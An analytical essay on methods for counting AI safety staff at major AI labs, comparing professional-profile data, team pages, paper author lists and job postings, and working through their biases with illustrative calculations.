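Checking Glass.ai's list would be much easier than making a new one. The firm tells customers in *Research the Global Business Landscape with AI* that they can trace every piece of information in its datasets back to its source. If that holds for the 373 people on the list, Glass.ai could let an independent checker draw 100 of them at random and look at the evidence for each, without publishing any names. If 80 were safety staff, the 95% interval for the number of safety staff on the whole list would be about 273 to 323. This would remove most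 of the doubt about people wrongly included, but not about people Glass.ai missed.

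## Missing and outdated profiles

A profile count can be wrong even if every job is classified correctly, because the people who list a lab on their profiles are not exactly the people who work there. Employees who have no profile, or whose profile still shows their previous employer, make the count too low. Former employees who still list the lab make it too high. In the formula for correcting a count, the missing employees lower recall and the former employees lower precision.

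If a safety researcher leaves Anthropic for OpenAI and doesn't update her profile, an analyst who relies on it counts her at Anthropic and misses her at OpenAI. The combined total for the two labs is still right, but the difference between their counts is off by two.

### Who has a profile

Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) explains how the firm estimates US employment from about 104 million profiles, which cover roughly 65% of the country's workforce. That figure excludes interns, freelancers, self-employed people, full-time students, people on leave and anyone whose employer has fewer than five visible profiles. These exclusions would probably remove many of the contract red-teamers and bug bounty participants who make safety headcounts hard to interpret.

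Professional profiles cover office workers, large firms and big cities better than manual workers, small firms and rural areas, so an AI lab in San Francisco should have much better coverage than the average employer. Revelio explains its method using coverage rates of 90% for engineers in California and 25% for nurses in Vermont, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

Less is known about profile coverage outside the United States, which matters for Google DeepMind because much of its staff is in London. According to its *Methodologies*, Revelio Labs measures coverage by occupation in the United States, where detailed government statistics exist, and uses international data to extrapolate to other countries.

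Revelio's weights adjust for occupation, location, industry and employer but not for seniority, and the mix of junior and senior staff at a lab can change quickly. According to Financial Express, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. If junior and senior staff differ in how often they have profiles, the share of Anthropic's staff with profiles will have changed too.

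### How late a job change appears

A job change reaches a commercial dataset after two delays. The first is the *reporting lag*, the time the employee takes to update her profile. Revelio Labs notes that people are particularly slow to do this after a layoff. The second is the time until a data supplier next copies the profile. An analyst who reads profiles on LinkedIn herself avoids only the second delay.

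Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured the second delay in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*. They reconstructed how US profiles in Revelio's data looked each month from August 2020 to January 2026. When a profile changed, the median gap between the last copy of the old version and the first copy of the new one was 58 days. If the change was equally likely to have happened at any point in a gap of that length, it took 29 days on average to appear in Revelio's data. For about one change in ten, the gap was longer than four months, so the average delay was more than two months.

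A dataset can be newer than many of the profiles in it. *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue page from the university data service WRDS, describes a dataset of more than 1.1 billion profiles that is updated monthly. A September file may still describe someone as she appeared in July.

### What growth and departures do to the count

These delays matter most at a company that is hiring fast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab has 1,000 employees and doubles in size every eight months. Everyone has a profile, nobody leaves, and a new job takes two months to appear. The profiles then show the workforce as it was two months ago:

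share of staff shown = 2^(−2/8) ≈ 84%

The analyst finds 841 people and misses 159. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of growth and other delays.

| Time the lab takes to double | New jobs appear 1 month late | 2 months late | 4 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 12 months | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 24 months | 97% | 94% | 89% |

A comparison between labs can be inaccurate even if employees at each lab take equally long to update their profiles. With a two-month delay, a safety team of 100 that doubles every eight months would appear to have 84 people, while a team of 100 that doubles every two years would appear to have 94.

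Suppose 2% of staff leave each month and take three months to update their profiles. That produces about 2 × 3 = 6 outdated profiles per 100 staff. The exact figure is closer to 5 because the lab was smaller when those people left.

A lab that loses people and still doubles every eight months has to hire replacements as well, so more of its employees are new. In the lab of 1,000, the number hired in the past two months rises from 159 to about 196. The profiles therefore show 1,000 − 196 + 53 = 857 people, or 86% of the true total, rather than the 90% you would get by adding the 6 to the 84. The list is less accurate than that total suggests, since it omits almost a fifth of the staff and includes 53 people who have left.

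At a lab that has stopped growing, the count is too high instead. If the lab hires 20 people a month to replace the 20 who leave, the count misses 40 new employees and includes 60 former ones, giving a total of 1,020 instead of 1,000. A hiring freeze or a round of layoffs can therefore turn an undercount into an overcount without any change in how people use LinkedIn.

### How Revelio adjusts its figures

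Revelio corrects for delay by *nowcasting*, which means estimating the present from incomplete recent data. It compares an old snapshot of a company's workforce with later ones to see how many arrivals and departures were missing at first. In a simple version, if early snapshots usually show 60% of the hires that eventually appear for a month, and the latest snapshot shows 30 hires, the estimate is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Revelio's model also accounts for seasonal patterns, layoffs and each company's hiring history.

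Scaling up recent counts to allow for late profile updates works best when people keep updating their profiles at about the same pace. It is also easier for a whole company than for a small team. Suppose a safety team normally hires five people a month and three of them show up at first. If one more person updates her profile early, the estimate rises from five to almost seven.

To correct for people with no profile, Revelio Labs weights each visible employee by one divided by the chance that a similar employee appears in the data. An engineer counts as about 1.1 people at 90% coverage, and a nurse counts as four at 25%. Revelio tells its customers that these adjustments are why its headcounts contain decimals. A figure such as 212.4 employees is an estimate that nobody can check against a list of names.

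For countries outside the US, Revelio Labs multiplies the occupation's coverage rate by the country's, which assumes that the two are independent. If the rates are 90% for engineers and 60% for a country, the method gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, so 400 visible engineers become an estimated 741. But engineers there may use LinkedIn far more than other workers there do. If 80% of them have profiles, the true number is 500.

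Revelio's US method adds a multiplier for each company, calculated by comparing the number of visible staff with an outside figure, such as the headcount in a listed company's annual report. This is probably the most useful correction for an AI lab, but it needs a reliable total. Anthropic had no such annual report while it was private, and Alphabet's covers the rest of Google as well as Google DeepMind.

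### Who has checked the adjustments

To test its method, Revelio Labs compared monthly changes in its estimate of US employment with changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. It reports the correlation as 0.74 in one part of the document and 0.80 in another. Either figure compares well with the 0.70 correlation between the same survey and a rival estimate from the payroll company ADP.

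However, that test is weak evidence about AI labs. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so it could stay high even if Revelio missed a third of the staff at every lab. Errors in different industries can also cancel out in a national total. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used employee profiles to estimate that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. An error of 50 people would be negligible in that total, but it would be over 40% of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic.

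Other work on the data comes from people with some stake in it. The study of profile changes has four authors, two of whom work at Revelio, and it measured how people edit their profiles, not whether Revelio's headcounts are right. People Data Labs, which sells a competing product, attributes errors in LinkedIn's headcounts to poor-quality profiles, mistakes in matching people to companies, and confusion between parent companies and subsidiaries. The last is a real problem for Google DeepMind. Nobody independent appears to have published a test of Revelio's headcounts for individual AI labs.

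### Anthropic's prospectus as a check on the total

Outsiders got a much better total to test their counts against when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. According to thezvi, page 228 gives a headcount of about 5,300 at 30 September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers an amended version filed a week later, reports the same figure and growth of about 170% in a year.

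Other figures in the coverage are consistent with this headcount. Mint reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months, and thezvi puts revenue for that period at $35 billion, which implies about 5,300 employees. The match makes a misprint unlikely, but it doesn't independently confirm the headcount because all of these figures come from Anthropic.

Growth of 170% means Anthropic had about 1,960 employees a year earlier and its headcount was doubling roughly every 8.4 months, so the eight months in the example above is realistic. Growth had been somewhat slower before that. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, a doubling about every nine months.

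*Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart that The Information last updated on 18 May, puts the company's headcount at around 3,000. If headcount grew at a steady rate over the year to September, it would have been about 3,670 on that date, and the estimate would be 18% too low. The gap could be explained if the estimate was about two and a half months out of date, but its basis is unclear, and it may not come from profiles at all. Anthropic may also have hired faster over the summer, in which case 3,000 could have been nearly right in May.

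The prospectus would allow a cleaner test of coverage. Someone with access to profile data could divide the number of people who listed Anthropic as their employer on 30 September by the headcount of 5,300. A count of 4,500 would give 85%. They would still have to check a sample for former employees. If 200 of the 4,500 had left, coverage would be 81%.

### Why safety staff may differ from the rest

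Even an exact ratio of profiles to employees for the whole company could mislead someone counting safety staff, because the ratio may differ by role. Salespeople have a reason to keep a good LinkedIn profile, since customers look them up. A researcher may rely on a personal website and a list of papers, or may not want recruiters to find her. But safety researchers who want to attract collaborators may be unusually visible. There is no good evidence on which tendency is stronger.

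Suppose a lab has 600 technical staff, 75% of whom have profiles, and 400 other employees, 95% of whom do. An analyst finds 450 + 380 = 830 of the 1,000 employees, so coverage is 83%. If 80 of the technical staff work on safety and are as likely as other technical staff to have profiles, she finds 60 of them. Dividing by 83% gives the correct total for the company but only 72 safety researchers, which is 10% too low because technical staff are less likely than other employees to have profiles.

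At Anthropic, sales, finance and recruitment had been growing faster than technical jobs, so the company's overall LinkedIn coverage might rise only because it had hired more people who use LinkedIn heavily. To correct for this, an analyst would need the number of safety staff from another source, or at least the number of technical staff on the same date.

Profiles can also cover safety teams and the whole company at different rates if the two grow at different speeds. If the safety teams grow more slowly, a smaller share of their members are recent hires, so profiles will include a larger share of them than of the company's staff. If a lab has just expanded its safety teams, profiles are most likely to miss the new staff.

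### A March count in the autumn

The Glass.ai count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic appeared on 18 March 2026. If the company grew at a steady rate, it had about 3,100 employees then, and safety staff made up 3.8% of them. By the end of September it had 5,300 employees, 70% more. If safety staff had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 203 of them, still 3.8% of the company. Dividing the March count by the September total would give only 2.2%.

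The March figure may already have been out of date when it was published. If the profiles showed the workforce of two months earlier, 119 people in the data would correspond to about 140 at publication and about 240 by the end of September. These estimates are only illustrative, because Glass.ai also used other sources and Anthropic's safety teams may not have grown with the rest of the company. An old profile would also still name a team that has since closed, such as OpenAI's preparedness team.

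Profiles usually give start and end dates, so an analyst who kept her list of names from March could measure part of the error by searching again in September. If she counted 100 safety staff in March, she might later find 18 more whose profiles say they had started by March, and five from the original list whose profiles now say they had already left by then. Her corrected count for March would be 100 + 18 − 5 = 113, which still omits anyone who had no profile in September.

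An analyst who starts collecting profiles in September can use them for dates but should be wary of their job descriptions. Bloom and colleagues found that 19.7% of the US users in their sample had edited the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. In technology and information, the share was nearly a third. As a result, profiles from 2026 overstated by around 30% how often people had used AI terms for their jobs in 2022. Former lab employees could likewise add "safety" to an old job because it has become more attractive to have worked on. The analyst can't see who made that change without an earlier copy of the profiles, such as one saved in March.

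## Counting from team pages and paper author lists

Team pages and paper author lists can include safety researchers whom a profile count misses because they have no LinkedIn profile. Both sources also have gaps, which are widest at the large labs.

### Why team pages suit small organisations

When Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the AI safety field in 2022, he ranked his sources by reliability. He put web pages that listed an organisation's researchers first, ahead of asking people who worked there, scraping publications and forum posts, and using LinkedIn's employee figures. Most of the organisations on his list were small non-profits and university groups, which often name all their researchers online. The website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, listed one leader and nine research staff, so he cut his estimate for it from 15 to 10.

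He estimated that Redwood Research, another small non-profit, had 12 technical safety researchers, with a range of 10 to 20. He was much less sure about the labs. He estimated 15 at Anthropic, with a range of 5 to 40, and 20 at DeepMind, with a range of 5 to 60.

A lab with thousands of employees has little reason to publish a full staff list, but it may have a page for one of its safety teams. If that page names 30 people, the lab probably has at least 30 safety staff, but the page doesn't show how many people work on teams that have no page. At a large lab, team pages are therefore more useful for testing the recall of a profile search than for counting all safety staff.

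Even a complete page can mislead. McAleese first estimated that five people at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did non-technical AI safety research. A reader objected that the centre's list of people connected with AI included many affiliates, advisers and co-founders but only about three research staff. McAleese then counted three full-time researchers and four research affiliates. He kept his estimate at five but widened the range, then lowered it to three after another objection.

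Everyone listed on the page did have some connection with the centre, but an affiliate might work there two days a week or attend one meeting a year, and a list of names rarely shows which. The seven people he counted could have amounted to between a little over three and nearly seven full-time equivalents.

Including students can change a count even more. On the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, McAleese counted eight researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. The total was therefore 8, 29 or 40, depending on whom he included. He was willing to treat students and interns as full-time researchers, but he doubted that all 40 people worked there full time, so he estimated 25. Another reader thought many of the people listed didn't do AI safety research.

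### From papers to people

For DeepMind and OpenAI, McAleese also used publications. He scraped the papers that DeepMind had tagged as safety research and counted the unique authors. For OpenAI, he decided himself which publications were about safety, then counted their authors the same way. From these counts and his other sources, he estimated that each lab had about 20 technical safety researchers.

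His description of the procedure takes up a few lines of a footnote and leaves out several decisions that affect the result. A full author count has seven steps:

1. Choose a period, such as the calendar year 2025.
2. Collect what the lab published in that period and decide which papers are about safety.
3. Copy out the authors' names.
4. Merge different versions of the same person's name.
5. Establish where each author worked when they did the research.
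6. Remove co-authors from universities and other organisations.
7. Count the distinct people who remain.

The second step caused a problem for McAleese's comparison, because he relied on the company's judgement for DeepMind and his own for OpenAI. If DeepMind tagged papers generously, it would appear to have more safety researchers than OpenAI even if both had the same number.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model decide whether each paper with a match belonged in their dataset. An analyst could apply one rule like this to several labs. But their dataset would miss many lab papers because it covers only those conferences and excludes preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

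Databases of research papers can have even larger gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that OpenAlex, a large open database, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect them from the company's website. A count based on OpenAlex alone would therefore include no safety researchers from Anthropic.

Names in author lists can be hard to match to people. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Seed1.8 Model Card*, which describes a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, that some of the names in their author list are internal company aliases. An outsider may be unable to match an alias to a profile or an earlier paper. The list also includes Aoxue Zhang twice and Di Wu twice. Each pair could be two colleagues who share a name or one person listed twice, but a program that deletes duplicates will always count one person.

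Papers usually list their authors' affiliations, but some authors have two. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single affiliation, with priority to the companies and universities they were studying. A professor who listed both Oxford and Google DeepMind would therefore be counted under Google DeepMind, because Oxford was not in the study. This is a reasonable way to assign papers, but in a headcount it would count a part-time adviser as a member of staff.

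A reorganisation can also change the count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) included DeepMind's papers but not those of Google Brain, a separate AI group at Google, until the two merged in April 2023. An author count with the same boundary would gain all of Google Brain's safety researchers that month without Google hiring anyone.

Removing outside co-authors matters because many papers are collaborations. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. This adjustment shrank their sample of papers from companies and universities by about two-fifths. If lab safety papers have a similar mix of authors, an analyst who skips the sixth step could count many people who have never worked at the lab.

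### Two papers and a model card

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers released two safety papers, *Monitoring monitorability* and *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions*. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the first with 12 authors and the second with seven. Counting different names gives 19 authors, but Mia Glaese on the first paper and Amelia Glaese on the second are very probably the same person, which would make the total 18.

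An analyst can exclude people who only occasionally work on safety by requiring at least two safety papers. Here that rule would leave one person, Glaese. If the analyst had failed to match the two versions of her name, it would leave nobody.

Labs also release a *model card* or *system card* with many new models. It describes what the model can do, how the lab tested it and what safeguards it has. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 90 contributors to two OpenAI models. If an analyst counts this card as a third safety paper, her total rises from 18 people to more than 100. The number of people with at least two papers rises from one to at least four, because Bowen Baker, Boaz Barak and Jakub Pachocki are each listed on the card and one of the December papers.

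Many of the new names don't belong in a count of safety researchers. The contributors appear alphabetically without their roles, so Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is listed the same way as Johannes Heidecke, who was later one of its two named safety leaders. The two-paper rule doesn't solve this, because Pachocki passes it even though he was OpenAI's chief scientist and responsible for far more than safety.

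Google DeepMind's lists have the same problem. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists the contributors to a family of models without describing what each did. The list includes Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, and Anca Dragan, who has led its work on safety and alignment, but a reader would need another source to learn their roles.

The simplest solution is to leave these documents out, as Strauss and colleagues did with system cards. But this could miss engineers who spend all year testing models for dangerous abilities and have no other public credit. If a card lists contributors by role, the analyst can include only those under safety headings. Otherwise, she could leave the names out of the total and use them as leads to check elsewhere.

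### How the period and the two-paper rule change the total

The two-paper rule removes most authors in larger datasets as well. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written at least one paper on AI safety or ethics between 2020 and 2025 for the conferences they studied. Only 4,564, or 22%, had written two or more. The drop was steeper among authors who wrote only about safety, from 9,634 to 1,233, partly because someone with several papers is more likely to have one that touches on ethics, which moves them into a mixed category.

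This pattern is common in research. Lotka's law, which McAleese used in 2022 to describe posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the number of people who have written *x* papers as

number of people = C ÷ xⁿ

where C is the number who have written exactly one. McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted the forum best. If 80 people have written one post, the formula predicts about 16 with two and six with three. Adding up the whole series gives about 115 people, of whom 30% have written at least two posts.

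Most people in a count of everyone with at least one paper have only one. Some are full-time safety researchers who publish slowly, and others helped with a single project. Counting over a longer period adds more of both.

Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, who each average 0.8 safety papers a year, and 500 other researchers, who each average one every ten years. Nobody joins or leaves, and the papers appear at random. If r is a person's average number of papers a year and t is the length of the period in years, then:

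chance of at least one paper = 1 − e^(−rt)

chance of at least two papers = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

The table shows the resulting counts. The correct answer is always 100.

| Period | Papers required | Safety researchers found | Other researchers included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 55 | 48 | 103 |
| 2 years | 1 | 80 | 91 | 171 |
| 3 years | 1 | 91 | 130 | 221 |
| 1 year | 2 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
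| 2 years | 2 | 48 | 9 | 57 |
| 3 years | 2 | 69 | 18 | 87 |

Counting everyone with at least one paper in a one-year period gives almost exactly the right total, but only by luck, since nearly half the people on the list are not safety researchers. Extending the period to three years more than doubles the total. Requiring at least two papers in three years gives a slightly low total but a much more accurate list, with 69 safety researchers among its 87 people.

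Because people join and leave labs, a three-year count includes researchers who left in the first year, and the two-paper rule excludes many who have just arrived. The second problem is severe at Anthropic, where growth of about 170% in a year means at least 63% of the staff in September 2026 had been there for less than a year. Few of them would have had time to publish two safety papers from the company.

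### People whom no rule classifies well

A researcher's publication list doesn't reliably show whether safety is her main job. If she has written ten papers and only one is about safety, she probably works mainly on something else. But labs keep most of their capabilities research private, as a reader pointed out in response to Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of three labs' publications. Someone who spends nearly all her time making models more powerful may therefore have just one recent public paper, and if it is about safety, she would look like a full-time safety researcher.

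Safety engineers who never publish pose the opposite problem, because an author count misses them whatever period or rule the analyst chooses. The Future of Life Institute, which collects technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks, found none from xAI or Z.ai between 2023 and the end of May 2026. An author count based on that collection would be zero for both companies, although both had told the institute that they had people on safety teams.

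Fellows can make the total much too high. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and a fellow's paper may come out after she has left. Suppose a lab runs back-to-back four-month groups of 20 fellows, and all of them publish with the lab as their affiliation. A two-year author count would include six groups, or 120 people, although the lab never had more than 20 at once. The analyst could list fellows separately if their papers identify them. Otherwise, she would have to look up what each person did next.

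Mentoring programmes create a similar problem. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supervise students at MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. A student with a Google DeepMind mentor may do most of the work on a paper without ever being employed by the lab. The sixth step should remove her as an outside co-author but keep her mentor, even if he contributed only an hour of advice a week.

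### Studies that count papers

The best-known studies of the labs' safety publications count papers rather than researchers. Delaney, Guest and Williams wanted to identify the kinds of safety research that companies were neglecting, so that governments and philanthropists could fund them. They looked for work on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To find it, they searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to find preprints with safety terms in the title. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company.

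They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best. Thirty-one were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, ten about making models robust to unusual inputs and nine about safety evaluations. An earlier version missed relevant preprints because of an error in their code, which they corrected in September 2024. An author count that relied on the same code would have missed those preprints' authors too.

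The 80 papers can't be converted into a number of people, because one paper might have three authors and another 40, and the same researcher might have co-written ten. The first-author rule would also leave out a preprint led by a university student, even if five lab employees had worked on it. A category with no papers might still have had people working on it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it had goals its developer didn't intend. By 2026, staff at all three labs were mentoring students in that area.

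Strauss and colleagues built on this dataset but used a much broader definition, which included policy research and problems that appear after a product's release. They covered five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. Because they searched more organisations, years and subjects, their larger total isn't evidence that the labs had become more productive.

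The Future of Life Institute's collection is more recent and closer to a narrow definition of safety research. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to May 2026. The collection leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
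|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

This collection would be a good starting point for an author count because somebody has already done the second step for several labs. The analyst would still have to extract the names and check the affiliations. She would also have to use the same period for every lab, since Google DeepMind published nearly twice as many of these papers as Anthropic in 2023 and fewer than half as many in 2025.

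### When publication policy changes

OpenAI's total fell from 12 papers in 2024 to 9 in 2025. Fewer people may have been working on safety, or researchers may have written longer papers, taken on slower projects or published less of their work. An author count could fall for the same reasons.

Labs have several reasons not to publish some of their work. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make a model more useful, so publishing it may help competitors, and that details of a defence may help attackers get around it. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. These reasons apply more to some subjects than to others. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, while work on stopping jailbreaks can be risky. If a lab moved 20 people from interpretability to jailbreak defence, an author count might miss most of them even though all 20 still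 worked on safety.

A publication delay can also have a large effect on the count. In the lab from the earlier example, 55 of the 100 safety researchers publish at least one safety paper in a normal year. Suppose that on 1 January the lab starts holding every paper for six months. Only half a year's work comes out by December, so the number of safety researchers with a paper falls by 40%, to 33, even though the same 100 people are doing the same work. The next year it returns to 55.

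Where a lab publishes also matters. Finke collected 86 posts from Anthropic's research page, 59 from OpenAI's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list, then had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. Anthropic's safety share had clearly fallen over time, which surprised him. But a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which Finke's program hadn't searched. He agreed he would need to add it. An author count based on the main research page would have missed anyone who published only on the other site.

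To find out whether a drop in the author count comes from staffing or publishing, an analyst can look up the current jobs of people who signed safety papers one year but not the next. If 35 of 40 such people are still on the lab's safety teams, the lab has mostly changed what it publishes. If 35 have moved to other employers, the safety teams may have shrunk, unless the lab has replaced those who left with people who haven't published yet.

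## Counting from job postings

Most author counts and profile counts will miss a safety engineer who never publishes and whose profile gives only a generic title. The posting for her job may still describe her work in detail, because the lab wanted the right people to apply. But an analyst needs much more information to estimate headcount from postings.

### People employed and people joining

A headcount is a *stock*, the number of people in a group on one date. Hiring is a *flow*, the number who join over a period. One equation connects them:

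staff next period = staff now + hires − departures

For a safety team inside a lab, hires include colleagues who transfer in from other teams, and departures include those who transfer out.

Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 safety researchers, and each advertises and fills 40 safety jobs. Ten researchers leave the first lab, which ends the year with 130. Fifty leave the second, which ends with 90. An analyst who had only the ads could not tell which lab had grown or how many researchers either had started with.

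Most counts of ads cover those open on a single day, which adds another unknown:

hires per year = open ads × hires per ad × 12 ÷ months each ad stays open

If a lab keeps 30 ads open and hires one person per ad, it hires 180 people a year when each job takes two months to fill and 40 when each takes nine months. If recruitment slows, the number of open ads can rise while the number of hires falls.

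### Why an ad is not a hire

Denain and Hutcheson warn that one ad might produce ten hires or none, and three of the 436 ads listed on Anthropic's *Join our team* on 23 April 2026 illustrate this. One, for an engineering manager, had "(Multiple Roles)" in the title. Another invited applications to the AI safety stream of the company's fellowship, which takes people in groups. A third, for a research manager in interpretability, asked only for an "Expression of Interest", so there may have been no vacancy.

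A job advertised in two cities can be counted twice. Anthropic listed sales jobs for French, Portuguese and Spanish speakers, each once in London and once in Dublin. Those six ads could represent six jobs, or three that the company would fill in either city. Anthropic also had separate ads in San Francisco and London for alignment researchers, whereas OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* covers both cities in one ad. If each company wanted one person in each city, Anthropic would appear to be hiring twice as many people as OpenAI.

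Some ads stay up for many months. Anthropic first published *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) in October 2025 and was still updating it the following August. In January, the ad had the same number but a different title, *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*. Counting by title would give two jobs, while counting by ad number would give one. Neither count would show how many people, if any, Anthropic hired through the ad.

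Even when an ad disappears, the reason is unclear. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Join our team*, from 7 March 2026, listed a job for a red team engineer on the Safeguards team, which works on preventing misuse. The job was missing from the April list, and then Anthropic posted *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) in July. The company might have filled the first job and wanted a second engineer, or it might have failed to find anyone and tried again.

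Other hires never involve a public ad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board, often hears from employers who want people with many years of experience but may not advertise those jobs, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Its headhunting service carried out 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, according to De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*. Most of those organisations were probably not AI labs, but labs can recruit the same way. Some companies also retrain their own staff without advertising externally, according to *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, a page by Lightcast, which sells job-market data.

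### A careful count of AI developers

The best model for counting from job ads is *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), the study behind CSET's estimate of 519,000 AI development workers in the United States. Rathinam and Kinoshita used Lightcast's data to count ads for AI developers, then used employee profiles to estimate the number of developers.

They define an AI development job as one that requires specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This is much narrower than the usual definitions. CSET explains that some researchers count everyone in certain occupations, and others count any ad that mentions an AI skill, even if the person hired would only use AI tools.

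For unclear cases, the experts who labelled the ads asked whether the job contributed directly to AI development and whether it required technical AI skills. They included a job if the answer to the first question was a clear "yes", or if it was "maybe" and the answer to the second was "yes". This rule is looser than the written definition because it admits jobs that require no technical AI skills, as long as they contribute directly. It includes a project manager on an AI development team but not a cloud database administrator.

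The experts labelled 1,023 ads by hand and found 230 for AI development jobs. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules for labelling ads automatically. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted as evidence for AI development, and the job title "attorney" counted as evidence against it. Other rules used a language model to judge the duties. A program combined the results into provisional labels for 50,000 ads, which the researchers used to train a simple statistical classifier.

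They tested the classifier on 108 ads that they had labelled by hand, 45 of them for AI development. It flagged 50 ads, of which 43 were correct, so its precision was 86% and its recall 96%. (A table in the study gives 63 AI development ads and 45 others, but the reported rates only work if those two numbers are swapped.)

Those rates may not hold for the full dataset. The researchers had added ads that mentioned AI or machine learning to their sample, so AI development jobs made up 42% of the test. In the full dataset, the classifier flagged only 1.6 million of the 484.6 million ads, or about 0.3%. It had wrongly flagged seven of the 63 irrelevant ads in the test, or 11%, and at that rate it would have flagged more than 50 million ads in the full dataset. The true error rate on irrelevant ads must be far lower there, because most ads are for jobs that nobody would confuse with AI development.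 Someone would need to check a random sample of the 1.6 million flagged ads to find the classifier's precision on the full dataset.

The 1.6 million ads date from January 2010 to February 2026, and 331,445 of them are from 2025. CSET's older method, which identified ads by occupation, found 80 million in the same data.

Rathinam and Kinoshita took the share of each occupation's job ads that were for AI development and multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation. For data scientists the share was 52%, so 10,000 data scientists would count as 5,200 AI developers. Adding up all occupations gave an estimated 519,000 AI developers for March 2026.

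This assumes that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs as of advertised ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption could cause large errors in a growing field. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of whom develop AI, and employers advertise 50 AI development jobs and 150 others. AI development makes up 25% of the ads, so the method gives 250 AI developers instead of 100.

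The study's totals also show why researchers shouldn't count ads as hires. In 2025, employers posted nearly two ads for every three AI developers working the following March. If each ad had led to one lasting hire, almost two-thirds of those developers would have been new hires.

### Applying the method to safety jobs

The first half of CSET's method would be easier with only a few labs. An analyst could read all 436 of Anthropic's ads without a classifier in about 15 hours, at two minutes each. She would have to write a new definition and judge each ad by the duties it lists, since Anthropic describes the whole company in terms of safety.

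The second half would probably fail. She would need to know how many people at the lab work in each occupation, but many profiles list only "member of technical staff". She would also have very few ads. If a lab had ten ads for research engineers and three were for safety jobs, one more safety ad would raise the safety share from 30% to 36% and increase her estimate of how many research engineers work on safety by about a fifth.

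The mix of jobs that labs are hiring for has also changed. Denain and Hutcheson found that the share of Anthropic's open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to 28%. By March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. But a lab with hundreds of researchers could easily post more ads for salespeople than for researchers if its sales department is new.

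### Counts of safety ads at the labs

Nobody appears to have published a sound count of safety ads at each major lab for 2025 or 2026. Denain and Hutcheson give no figure for safety. The closest is *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026), which analyses ads that 80,000 Hours listed under AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. It reports 645 ads at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek combined, including 253 at Anthropic.

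Of the 645 safety ads, 48.7% were tagged as needing information security skills and 37.1% as needing research skills, and some had both tags. The total could therefore give a very misleading impression of how many alignment researchers the labs wanted. The tags describe skills rather than subjects, so they can't separate alignment research from research on, say, computer security. Zurek notes that some jobs may appear more than once and that some ads may cover several hires. She doubts that this changes her results much, but she had no way to check.

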